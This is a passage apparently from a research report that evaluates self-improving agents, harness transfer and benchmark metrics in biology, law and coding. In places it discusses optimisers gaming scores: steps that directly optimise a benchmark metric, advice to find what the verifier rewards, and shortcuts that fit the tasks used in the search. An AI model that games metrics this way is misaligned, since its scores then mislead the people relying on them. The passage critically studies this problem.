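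Rounding can still improve the score, for a reason that has nothing to do with biology. Suppose the benchmark splits a dataset evenly and each cell has 1,000 molecules in each half. A rare gene has an expected count of 0.1 per half, so about one cell in ten has a single molecule in the test half and the rest have none. After rescaling, that molecule becomes log(1 + 10), or 2.40. The possible estimates then score as follows:

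| Estimate for every cell | Value after rescaling and logarithm | Mean squared error | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts, unchanged | 2.40 or 0 | 1.03 | 0 |
| True expected count of 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Rounded to 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Best possible single value | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The true expected count does worse than an estimate of zero because the benchmark takes logarithms before comparing values, and the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. Estimates for rare genes therefore come out too high on this metric, and rounding them down helps. Single-cell tables are full of rare genes, so this could explain much of SIA's gain. One test would be to correct MAGIC's output for the logarithm without rounding it. If the score also rose to about 0.289, the gain would not depend on using whole numbers.

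### What a second metric rules out

In the same example, the Poisson loss is lower for the true answer, 0.1, than for zero. An estimate of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss whenever a molecule is detected, so a scoring program has to replace the zero with a tiny number. If that number is one millionth, the average loss is 1.38, about four times as high.

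The effect on a whole dataset is harder to predict. The instructions for TTT-Discover recommend pushing values below 1 towards zero to reduce the Poisson loss, which may help when a method's low estimates start out too high. Hebbar and colleagues report no Poisson score for their program, which would need a scaled Poisson score of at least 0.92 to match MAGIC's combined score of about 0.61 on the pancreas data.

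Feng and colleagues use the second metric during the search in CURIO, a variant of TTT-Discover that also rewards the model for exploring unusual directions. They reward low mean squared error but reject any program whose scaled Poisson score on the pancreas data is below 0.97 or above 1. The lower limit, which they took from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, rules out MAGIC with the usual order of normalisation, which scores only about 0.55. On mean squared error, the two orders score the same to two decimal places on both held-out datasets. The upper limit rules out programs that seem to do better than copying the answers, which suggests a fault in the output or the scoring.

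Each search produces a series of programs, and a later one can be better on the pancreas data but worse on other tissues. Feng and colleagues picked the program with the lowest pancreas error and reported both of its held-out scores. Picking the best program for each tissue separately would have used the test data for selection and combined the scores of two different programs.

The paper's largest model, with 235 billion weights, averaged 0.716 on PBMC and 0.741 on Tabula over three runs. The same set-up without the exploration reward averaged 0.701 and 0.725. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so these differences of about 0.015 could be partly luck. Its headline gain of 10.8%, for a model with 8 billion weights, is less reliable. The baseline for that model has a higher PBMC score than a rival system, ShinkaEvolve, but does worse on both of the metrics that make up the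 score, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

### From a better score to better biology

Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that benchmark metrics "are inherently incomplete and do not guarantee biological validity for downstream tasks". Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the program for them, called it a simple improvement in keeping with MAGIC's approach, but wanted to see it compared with other methods on biologically relevant tasks. Some of the added steps directly optimise the benchmark's metric, which is one reason for caution.

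Biologists use denoised data to answer further questions, and each use suggests a test:

- **Cell types.** Researchers could group the cells by their denoised gene activity and compare the groups with types established independently, for example by sorting the cells with antibodies before sequencing. Too much smoothing would merge rare types into common ones.
- **Differences between groups.** Researchers often look for genes that are more active in diseased cells than in healthy ones. They could check the genes they find against bulk sequencing, which measures many cells together and is less noisy. They could also divide cells of one type into two random groups, where any difference is a false alarm.
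- **A fresh tissue.** Researchers could run the finished program, with no further changes, on data from a new organ and laboratory, then repeat the first two tests there.

The second test is particularly important for methods like MAGIC, which adjust each cell's values using those of its neighbours. After this adjustment, 100 cells no longer amount to 100 independent measurements. A statistical test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty and find differences that don't exist. Neither of the benchmark's metrics would detect this problem.

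Hou, Ji and colleagues (2020) ran tests of this kind on 18 methods in *A systematic evaluation of single-cell RNA-sequencing imputation methods*. Most methods brought the data closer to bulk measurements than no denoising did, but most did not improve the grouping of cells or the reconstruction of how cells develop. More accurate values therefore need not lead to better conclusions. MAGIC was among the most consistent performers. The study predates TTT-Discover and SIA, so it can't show whether the new programs help.

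Lewis and colleagues split the counts instead because sorted cells, artificial mixtures and bulk data each have limitations and are hard to combine into one number. A score based on split counts is reasonable for ranking methods automatically, but less suitable as the only goal of an optimiser that can try 25,600 programs.

### Questions from everyday research

Denoising is a small part of computational biology, and broader benchmarks test agents on other parts. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, cover routine research work with 1,912 tasks:

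| Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Finding and reading papers, patents and clinical trials | 1,287 |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | 400 |
| Finding the error in a laboratory protocol | 125 |
| Looking up facts in biological databases | 86 |
| Planning a complete DNA cloning experiment | 14 |

Two thirds of the tasks concern literature, so an average over all of them would mostly measure how well an agent finds and reads documents. The smallest category, cloning, has 14 tasks, which is too few to distinguish agents with similar scores. An agent that solves 7 of them scores 50%, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way. The 400 sequence tasks consist of 20 types with 20 versions each, so they are less varied than 400 unrelated tasks would be.

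Grading depends on the task. Many primers (the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction) can be correct for the same job, so a program grades the agent's design by simulating the reaction instead of comparing the design with one stored answer. In 150 tasks about the quality of evidence, the agent has to explain why experts excluded a study from a systematic review. Contracted experts who had doctorates or were working towards one wrote and reviewed most of the other literature questions.

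LABBench2 succeeds LAB-Bench, where models had neared full marks or overtaken people on some parts. The new version drops multiple choice and often makes the agent find the material itself. Laurent and colleagues found that accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original across the models and kinds of task they compared. The questions changed along with the format, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of format alone. But it does show that a high score on one version doesn't guarantee a high score on a more realistic version of the same work.

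The questions about figures and tables come closer to separating the causes. Each question comes in three forms, in which the agent gets an image of the figure or table, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper first. An agent that does well only with the image can read figures and tables but has trouble locating them, which a better search tool in the harness might fix.

### Whole studies

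The original BixBench tested short pieces of biological data analysis. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the raw data from a published study, a research objective and a description of the methods, and asks it to reproduce the study's results. It covers 20 studies with 138 results to reproduce, such as tables of the genes that differ between two conditions. A program compares each of the agent's results with the published version and passes it if the similarity score is at least 0.80. Experts helped set this threshold so that a passing result keeps its main biological meaning.

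In August, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an average of 48% of each study's results, the highest score among 13 models. Three others scored 46% or 47%. With only one run per model on each of 20 studies, those differences are too small to rank the four. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average.

Models did much worse on studies with more raw data, averaging 37% on those with less than 50 GB and only 10% on those with more than 100 GB. It is less clear whether longer chains of analysis also lowered scores. Models passed 30% of the results that came directly from raw data, 44% of those one step further on, and 24% of those beyond that. If the buildup of errors alone explained the scores, the first group should have had the highest pass rate. The kinds of analysis at each step probably also differ in difficulty.

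Claude Opus 5's score fell to 41% because it put some of its results in the wrong format on three studies. Such errors have little to do with biology, and a scientist could often fix them in minutes. But the benchmark also makes the work easier by giving the agent the question and the method. Koch and colleagues specify the method because an agent that used a different but equally valid one could get different numbers and fail. Since the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can devise an analysis plan, a score of 48% is evidence only that it can carry one out.

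Terminal-Bench-Science covers more fields with fewer tasks in each. Scientists contributed 70 tasks from their own research, each with tests that check the agent's finished analysis, simulation or code. Nineteen are in the life sciences (eight in biology, six in medicine and health, four in neuroscience and one in ecology). In the first release, from August, Claude Opus 5 did best with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. Those figures cover all 70 tasks, including astronomy and engineering, so they don't measure performance in biology alone. They are low partly because reviewers rejected tasks that leading systems could already solve easily. The benchmark is useful for comparing agents, but its scores don't estimate the share of scientific work that an agent can do.

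### Drug discovery

*TxBench-PP* (2026) makes open-ended drug discovery work checkable by giving agents data from early drug testing and asking for the decision that the data support. Many of its tasks penalise answers based on what is generally known about a drug, so an agent has to use the data it is given. The benchmark covers only one stage in the development of small-molecule drugs, and its developers don't present it as a test of drug discovery as a whole.

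*SMDD-Bench* (2026) has agents design molecules in five types of task, such as improving a promising compound or joining fragments into a larger one. For the three types that require a new design, the developers have a molecule that meets every requirement, which they don't show the agent. These tasks are therefore known to be solvable, and an agent can pass with a different molecule. But the requirements are limited to what a computer can check, so a molecule that meets them may still fail in laboratory tests.

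*El Agente Fármaco* (2026) uses 22 computational drug-discovery tasks to compare three harnesses running the same model, GPT-6 Sol. The harnesses are a specialised agent with its own database and workflow system, the same agent with plain access to the underlying scientific tools, and Codex. Each harness attempts every task three times, and each of the 198 attempts is judged three times. The repeats help to separate real differences from luck in a single run or judgement, a check that SIA's denoising result lacks. Comparing the two versions of the specialised agent is cleaner than comparing either with Codex, because both versions could search the web through a model and the description of Codex's set-up mentions no such tool. If Codex did worse, a lack of web search could be the reason.

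## Whether a tuned agent keeps its gain on other tasks

An agent's gain can come from changes to its harness, its weights or both. Hebbar and colleagues never tried SIA's three tuned agents on one another's tasks, but other researchers have moved harnesses and trained models to new tasks and measured how much of the gain remained. A harness is code that people can read, so they can often see which rule fails on a new task and why. Training changes millions or billions of weights, and it can help or harm abilities that nobody thought to test.

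### Meta-Harness on new datasets and new models

Lee and colleagues built Meta-Harness, which consists of a coding agent and a folder of files. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, writes a new harness. A separate program scores it on the search set and saves its code, scores and full logs in the folder. The agent can read anything in the folder before writing the next harness. On the command-line tasks, it read a median of 82 files each time, about 40% of them logs of earlier runs.

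On text classification, the median harness scored 50.0% on the search set when the agent could see the full logs, compared with 34.6% when it could see only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the logs to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%.

The best text harness builds a prompt that lists the possible answers, gives the most relevant solved example for each, and then shows pairs of very similar cases with different answers. For a criminal case, one pair might be a theft and an embezzlement with nearly the same facts. This method isn't specific to law, but it didn't help equally on the three datasets used in the search. Compared with ACE, a hand-designed harness that keeps notes on past cases, it scored 16 points higher on criminal charges and 9 higher on diagnosing diseases, but 2 lower on chemistry.

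Lee and colleagues then ran the finished code on nine new datasets. The harness still received solved examples from each one, so they were testing its way of using examples and not its knowledge of the old tasks. The table compares it with ACE and with a plain "few-shot" harness that puts 32 solved examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Meta-Harness | ACE | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of scientific citations (SciCite) | 53.3% | 40.7% | 38.7% |
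| Types of financial figure (FiNER) | 67.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Amazon star ratings | 60.0% | 48.0% | 53.3% |
| Financial sentiment | 94.0% | 96.7% | 90.7% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 46.0% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 82.7% | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| News topics | 86.7% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Scientific inference (SciTail) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 77.3% | 68.7% | 76.7% |
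| Average | 73.1% | 70.2% | 69.6% |

Meta-Harness has the best average and the best score on six of the nine datasets, though on SciTail it ties with a few-shot harness that uses eight examples. If the test sets have about 150 cases each, as the percentages suggest, its leads on news topics and hate speech are only one case each. Almost half of its total lead over ACE comes from SciCite, and without that dataset its average lead falls from 2.9 points to 1.7.

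The results also vary too much between datasets to predict the result on a tenth. If the nine are a random sample of text classification tasks, the 2.9-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues have good evidence that their harness works beyond the three datasets it was tuned on, but much weaker evidence that it would usually beat ACE on other datasets.

In a mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether a harness chosen for its results with one model still helps when the model changes. They searched for harnesses using 250 olympiad problems, picked the one that worked best with gpt-oss-20b, and tested it on 200 new problems with five models. The harness looks up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000 and adds a few to the prompt. It sorts each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and chooses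 examples differently for each group. Compared with using no examples, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points.

The paper describes all five models as held out, but gpt-oss-20b helped to choose the harness. Including it doesn't inflate the result, because it gained only 3.0 points and the other four averaged about 5.1. BM25, a simpler, standard method that finds examples by matching words, gained 3.4 points, so the search added only 1.3. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a method that matches texts by meaning gained 8.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the tuned harness. Most of the benefit that transferred therefore came from looking up solved problems, which engineers already knew how to do.

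### The same kind of harness with 64 attempts

Kim and colleagues repeated the Meta-Harness search with gpt-oss-20b and moved the resulting text harness to three of the same nine datasets. Their conclusion sounds like the opposite of Lee and colleagues', but the two sets of results largely agree. The table gives each group's gain or loss in points compared with a few-shot harness:

| Dataset | Lee and colleagues, one attempt | Kim and colleagues, one attempt | Kim and colleagues, 64 attempts |
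|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | +5.0 | Small gain | −6.0 |
| GoEmotions | +2.7 | Small gain | −8.0 |
| Banking77 | −3.3 | No gain | −11.3 |

With one attempt per case, both groups found gains on FiNER and GoEmotions but none on Banking77. The losses appear when each harness gets several attempts and a case counts as solved if any attempt is right. On FiNER and GoEmotions, the plain harness was ahead by the second attempt. Lee and colleagues reported only one-attempt accuracy on these datasets, so they could not have seen this.

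Banking77 is the clearest failure, and Kim and colleagues traced part of it to a rule in the code. If the solved examples contain at least 30 different labels, averaging under 40 characters, the harness uses a prompt that lists the labels and allows several in one answer, separated by semicolons. Banking77 has 77 short labels, so the rule selects this prompt, which suits criminal charges but not queries with a single correct label. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the model answered "order_physical_card; country_support". The answer scored zero even though it included the correct label, "country_support".

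More attempts don't help much with such a mistake, because the prompt makes it likely every time. After eight attempts, the plain harness had solved 91.1% of the Banking77 cases and the tuned one 80.1%. An engineer who spotted the rule could fix it in minutes by allowing only one label. Lee and colleagues cite this as an advantage of tuning code, since a bad rule is easier to see than a bad change to the weights.

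The semicolons can't explain the other two losses, because GoEmotions has 28 labels and the version of FiNER that Kim and colleagues used has 12, both too few to trigger the rule. A more likely cause is that the tuned harness makes its attempts too similar. The plain harness shuffles its examples before every attempt, so the model sees different prompts and has different chances to get a hard case right. The tuned harness selects the most relevant examples, which will often be the same from one attempt to the next. That would improve the typical attempt but reduce the variety across a set of 64.

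On LawBench too, the small model loses its early lead over the larger one as the number of attempts rises. Model size doesn't explain this. When Kim and colleagues tuned a harness for gpt-oss-120b, the model that Lee and colleagues had used, one-attempt accuracy on LawBench rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, but the share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts went from 60% to 59%.

For a bank that sorts customers' queries, one-attempt accuracy is the right measure, so Lee and colleagues' table is the more useful guide. The 64-attempt results matter for systems like SIA, which train a model on its own successes. With some training methods, the model learns nothing from a case if every attempt at it fails. A harness that makes easy cases more reliable but solves fewer hard ones could raise one-attempt accuracy while giving the model less to learn from.

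A harness can extend a model's abilities more when the task involves searching for information. Kim and colleagues also tuned harnesses for HotpotQA, a set of questions requiring facts from more than one Wikipedia page. One question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The plain harness used the question as its second search and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The tuned harness searched for a name it had found in the first step, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

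Even so, the gain was mostly on easier questions. Of the questions the benchmark labels hard, an 8-billion-weight model solved 71% at least once in 128 attempts with the plain harness and 71% to 73% with tuned ones. A 32-billion-weight model solved 78% with the plain harness. Kim and colleagues repeated the search with a larger share of hard questions, which raised one-attempt accuracy on them from 56.9% to 59.3% but didn't increase the number solved within 128 attempts.

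### Moving a harness between coding benchmarks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested whether gains carry over to new tasks from the same benchmark, which is a very small change. The researchers divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The search produced clear gains on the tasks it used, but these did not carry over to the 34 new tasks. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts that fit particular tasks, especially with weaker models. But a score near 50% on 34 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

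*HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a better result, even with a change of model. The researchers developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and then ran it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with a command-line-only harness, it raised Claude's score from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks and from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used in the search. The paper interprets this as evidence that the search found reusable improvements rather than fixes for one model or task. The held-out gain supports that interpretation. But the gain on the search tasks is more than twice as large, and Claude had no part in the search, so some of the changes are probably specific to those tasks.

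*Harmony Harness* (2026) used two benchmarks that ask for working and secure code. The researchers tuned a harness on each one and ran it on the other, using both Meta-Harness and their own system:

| Harness | Score on BaxBench | Score on SecRepoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 42.9% | 46.7% |
| Meta-Harness, tuned on the other benchmark | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Harmony Harness, tuned on the other benchmark | 57.1% | 70.0% |

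Harmony Harness stores general rules separately from those that apply to one benchmark, and transfers only the general ones to a new benchmark. Such a system should leave behind benchmark-specific rules like the semicolon rule for criminal charges. On SecRepoBench, the transferred harness gained 23.3 points, compared with 30 points for a harness tuned directly on that benchmark, which reached 76.7%.

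The scores in the table are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 30 tasks. If those are the sizes, Meta-Harness solved one task fewer than the starting harness on BaxBench and three fewer on SecRepoBench, which is weak evidence that it did harm. The researchers got more convincing evidence by running the harness tuned on BaxBench on CWEval, which has 357 tasks and asks for a single function instead of a larger program. Scores rose by about 14 points in both C and C++, two languages that BaxBench doesn't include. But all three benchmarks test secure programming, so the gain carried over to new tasks in the same domain, not to a new one.

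Gains have transferred less well to tasks that differ more from the original ones. *Beyond Final Scores* describes a harness that Claude Opus 4.8 developed on three tasks about making computer systems faster. The harness ended up with three pieces of advice: to find out what the verifier rewards, to try one larger change when the score stops rising, and to protect the best version from late mistakes. It improved results on other tasks of the same kind, including with a different model. Although the advice mentions no particular domain, the harness brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of AI research task.

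*MemoHarness* (2026) likewise found that learned changes helped on some new benchmarks but not others. Results involving LawBench were mixed. The changes transferred best from long tasks that require tools, perhaps because habits such as following instructions carefully help in many such tasks.

One possible remedy is to tune on several domains at once. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), most earlier work developed a separate harness for each benchmark. The paper's system draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, so a change has to work on all of them. The researchers then test the system on five other benchmarks. Including a task like Banking77 in such a search would have counted against the semicolon rule.

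Even a gain that transfers can have little practical value if the starting harness was poor, because the improved harness may still be worse than existing ones. *TransHarness* (2026) gives an example from HarnessOpt-Bench, where an automatically improved version of a simple harness did worse on held-out tasks than OpenCode, an established coding harness, when both used the same model.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

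Studies of how training transfers often start with mathematics because its answers are easy to check. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used reinforcement learning, as SIA does, to train models on mathematics problems. The models improved on new mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions, but only slightly on programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

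How far a gain transfers seems to depend as much on the domain tested as on the domain used for training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on one domain at a time and tested them on six: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. Training on other domains raised scores in mathematics, programming and science, particularly on easier tasks. Scores in the other three improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

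*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on any of four domains made the model better at mathematics, and training on other domains helped somewhat with science. Its results on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless it trained on those. Transfer can therefore work in only one direction, and a test of transfer from logic to mathematics is little evidence of transfer from mathematics to logic.

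*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests an explanation. Language models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in their original training, and reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task may help them use that knowledge. They see much less of the other three domains, so unrelated training has less knowledge to bring out. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern for harnesses, where most of the gain came from cases that the model could already solve occasionally. If the explanation is right, a higher mathematics score after training in another domain is weak evidence of a new general ability, because mathematics scores are unusually easy to raise.

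Transfer also depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model given the same mathematics training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen3's training made it better at programming, but not at every task. A transfer result for one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same training would affect another.

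Both this paper and *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also examined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. In the 2025 study, a model that learned mathematics this way fell below its starting level in several skills unrelated to reasoning. A model trained by reinforcement learning kept a more even set of skills, though it gained little outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning may preserve skills better partly because it starts from answers the model already produces, so the model has to change less. This is only a tendency, since models in the 2026 study sometimes lost abilities after reinforcement learning too. In that study, supervised fine-tuning made Gemma 3 worse in every domain outside mathematics.

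We can't tell from these results whether SIA's legal training made gpt-oss-120b better or worse at other tasks. The answer depends on the starting model, the training method and the test domain, and none of these studies used criminal charges or gene data for training. The legal training needn't harm other work, because it changed only a small adapter that a user could load for law and remove for programming. But the system would then consist of several specialised agents rather than one that had improved generally.

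### Two companies' specialised models

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, reports a broader gain. In a company paper, Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, describe how they retrained all the weights of two open Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. They write that performance also improved on tasks outside this focus, which they had not expected, and that the training almost completely avoided the usual loss of other abilities. They ran every model in the same harness, so differences between a Thomson model and its Qwen starting point come from the weights:

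| Benchmark | Large model before | Large model after | Small model before | Small model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3% | 78.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Tax average | 81.8% | 85.1% | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| General average | 73.5% | 76.7% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Long documents | 53.0% | 75.3% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| General agent tasks | 85.5% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2% | 73.7% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
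| Mathematics | 94.9% | 94.0% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Programming | 43.9% | 39.9% | 39.8% | 37.4% |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7% | 60.3% | 48.7% | 56.3% |

Both model sizes clearly improved on legal and tax tasks, but their general gains are much less clear. The large model's average across nine general benchmarks rose by 3.2 points, mostly because its score on long documents rose by 22.3 points. The other eight benchmarks rose by an average of 0.9 points. The small model already had a good score on long documents, and its general average rose by only 0.6 points.

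Legal and tax training probably isn't the main reason for the jump on long documents either. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London also made Snowdon, a version of the same large Qwen model that they retrained to have different values. It scores 74.6% on long documents, almost as high as Thomson. Something about the original model's set-up or behaviour may have lowered its score on this test, and either kind of training may have fixed it.

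The improvement on general agent tasks is more convincing, since it appears in both model sizes, but it is also less surprising, because the training included a lot of practice with tools. Programming got worse in both sizes, by 4.0 and 2.4 points. The paper gives good evidence that a company can specialise a model with only small losses elsewhere, but weak evidence that legal and tax training makes a model better at unrelated work.

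Noeri, the company whose tuned model did well on Harvey's legal benchmark, tested its improvement system on eight uses. It specialises an open model for each one by changing the training data, the harness and the weights, and it describes the results as AIs that specialise "in different ways". The size of the advantage certainly varies. The table compares the best tuned system on each benchmark with the better of two commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol:

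| Benchmark | Noeri | Better commercial model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5% | 18.5% | +22.0 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4% | 35.8% | +14.6 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8% | 56.0% | +11.8 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0% | 55.4% | +10.6 |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1% | 61.0% | +5.1 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
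| DrugDiscoveryBench (drug discovery) | 75.7% | 75.8% | −0.1 |
| LABBench2 (biology research) | 80.0% | 81.4% | −1.4 |

These results also come from the company itself, and they measure its lead over competitors, not the gain from tuning. A small lead can mean that tuning did little or that the commercial models were already good. The gain can be measured on PRBench because Noeri also ran the untuned open model there. It scored 48.7%, so tuning added 17.3 points. The eight results support Noeri's claim that its method is useful in several fields. But the systems, like SIA's three agents, are specialised for different uses, so the scores don't show that tuning a system for law makes it better at biology.

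### Moving the whole method

A method for improving agents or programs can be useful in a new domain even if nothing it produced in the old domain is useful there. The best-known recent example is NVIDIA's AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), which Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced in March as a system for writing GPU kernels. AVO is a coding agent that works for days at a time. Its memory stores earlier versions and test results, and a supervisor suggests a new direction when progress stops.

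AVO was tested on attention, one of the main calculations in language models. In seven days it explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions of its kernel. On NVIDIA's B200 processor, the resulting kernel was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, another highly optimised kernel. AVO then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to a related form of attention, where it was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. All four figures are the largest gains on any configuration, so the typical gains were smaller.

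In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that AVO had scored 100% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. AVO, running on Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels in 25 games.

NVIDIA says that for ARC-AGI-3 it kept AVO's underlying agent, including the memory and the supervisor, and changed the tools and how it measured progress. It replaced the compiler and kernel timings with an interface that shows each game as a 64 by 64 grid of text symbols and lists the available actions. NVIDIA wrote this interface but took several ideas from VISTA, an earlier system for the same benchmark. The engineers therefore adapted AVO to the benchmark, though they did not give it the rules of the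 games.

The result shows that one agent design can work in two very different domains, which SIA's separately tuned harnesses don't show. But it doesn't show that anything AVO learned from kernels helped with the games, and NVIDIA itself writes that "what transfers is not domain knowledge". The seven-day run improved a kernel but did not change the agent's design, so there was no targeted gain in the agent to carry over.

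It is also unclear how much AVO's design contributed. Claude Opus 5 scores about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark organisers' own test, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference between that score and AVO's to AVO, because the reasoning settings and the evaluation also differed. VISTA had already completed the same 183 levels with the same model, using 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a third harness that completed every level with Opus 5. Since three quite different harnesses did about equally well, the features they share, or the model, probably matter more than anything unique to AVO. A fairer test of AVO would compare it with a simple harness on both kernels and games, using the same model, interface and time limit.

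*VERSE* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The system improves the harness that does the task and, at the same time, the optimiser that rewrites it. The optimiser has its own notes, skills and tools for finding out why an attempt failed. The researchers developed the harness and optimiser on SWE-rebench, where agents fix problems in existing software, then moved them to Terminal-Bench. They also tried the reverse. In each case they allowed two further rounds of improvement in the new domain.

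The harnesses did not transfer. In the new domain they started out worse than a blank harness, and one or two rounds of changes only brought them up to about the blank level. The optimisers transferred better. After the move to Terminal-Bench, the versions of VERSE that kept their improved optimiser beat every version with a fixed one. One of them started with a blank harness and matched the best score from the original Terminal-Bench experiments within two rounds. In a new domain, the optimiser's experience in finding and checking faults was more useful than the finished agent.

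This agrees with the Hyperagents experiment, in which meta agents developed on two tasks helped with a third, grading mathematics. The two benchmarks in VERSE are much more alike, though, because both involve working with code on a computer. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing more, but so far only in limited settings.

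## Whether scores in different domains rise together

Running a tuned agent on new tasks tests directly whether its gain is general. Comparing existing scores across domains takes less work, but the evidence is indirect. Models that do well in one domain usually do well in others. If one underlying ability accounts for most scores, good results in law, kernels and biology would be evidence about many untested tasks.

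Models' rankings on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a programming test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

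### Factor analysis with five models

Suppose five models take three tests:

| Model | Law | Programming | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 55 | 70 |

The correlation between law and biology is 0.90, and programming has a correlation of 0.87 with each of them. Factor analysis is a way of working out whether a few hidden quantities could produce such correlations. With a single factor, the formula is

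z(m, t) = λ(t) × g(m) + e(m, t)

where z(m, t) is model m's score on test t, in standard deviations from the test's average, and g(m) is the model's level on the common factor. The loading, λ(t), is how strongly the test depends on that factor. Everything else that affects the score, including luck, goes into e(m, t).

If the e terms for different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for both law and biology and 0.92 for programming match the correlations, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90 and 0.95 × 0.92 is about 0.87. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which is about 90% for law and biology and 85% for programming. One factor can fit three correlations like these perfectly, so researchers need more than three tests to find out whether one factor is enough.

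Many studies use principal component analysis, a simpler related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. In this example, the first component captures 92% of the variation, slightly more than the factor's average of 88%, because a component also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

### How much one factor explains

Recent estimates for real models come from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and *CogBattery* (2026):

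| Source | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 common benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting reasoning settings separately | 12 common benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 common benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
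| *CogBattery* | 54 | Tasks based on human cognitive tests | 39% |

The share depends heavily on the choice of tests. It is highest for small sets of popular benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. A large common factor in such a set is weak evidence about work the set leaves out.

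The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Mixing old and new models raises them, because a model from 2019 will come last on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date could predict, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data are also consistent with no fall. In *CogBattery*, the first component has a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

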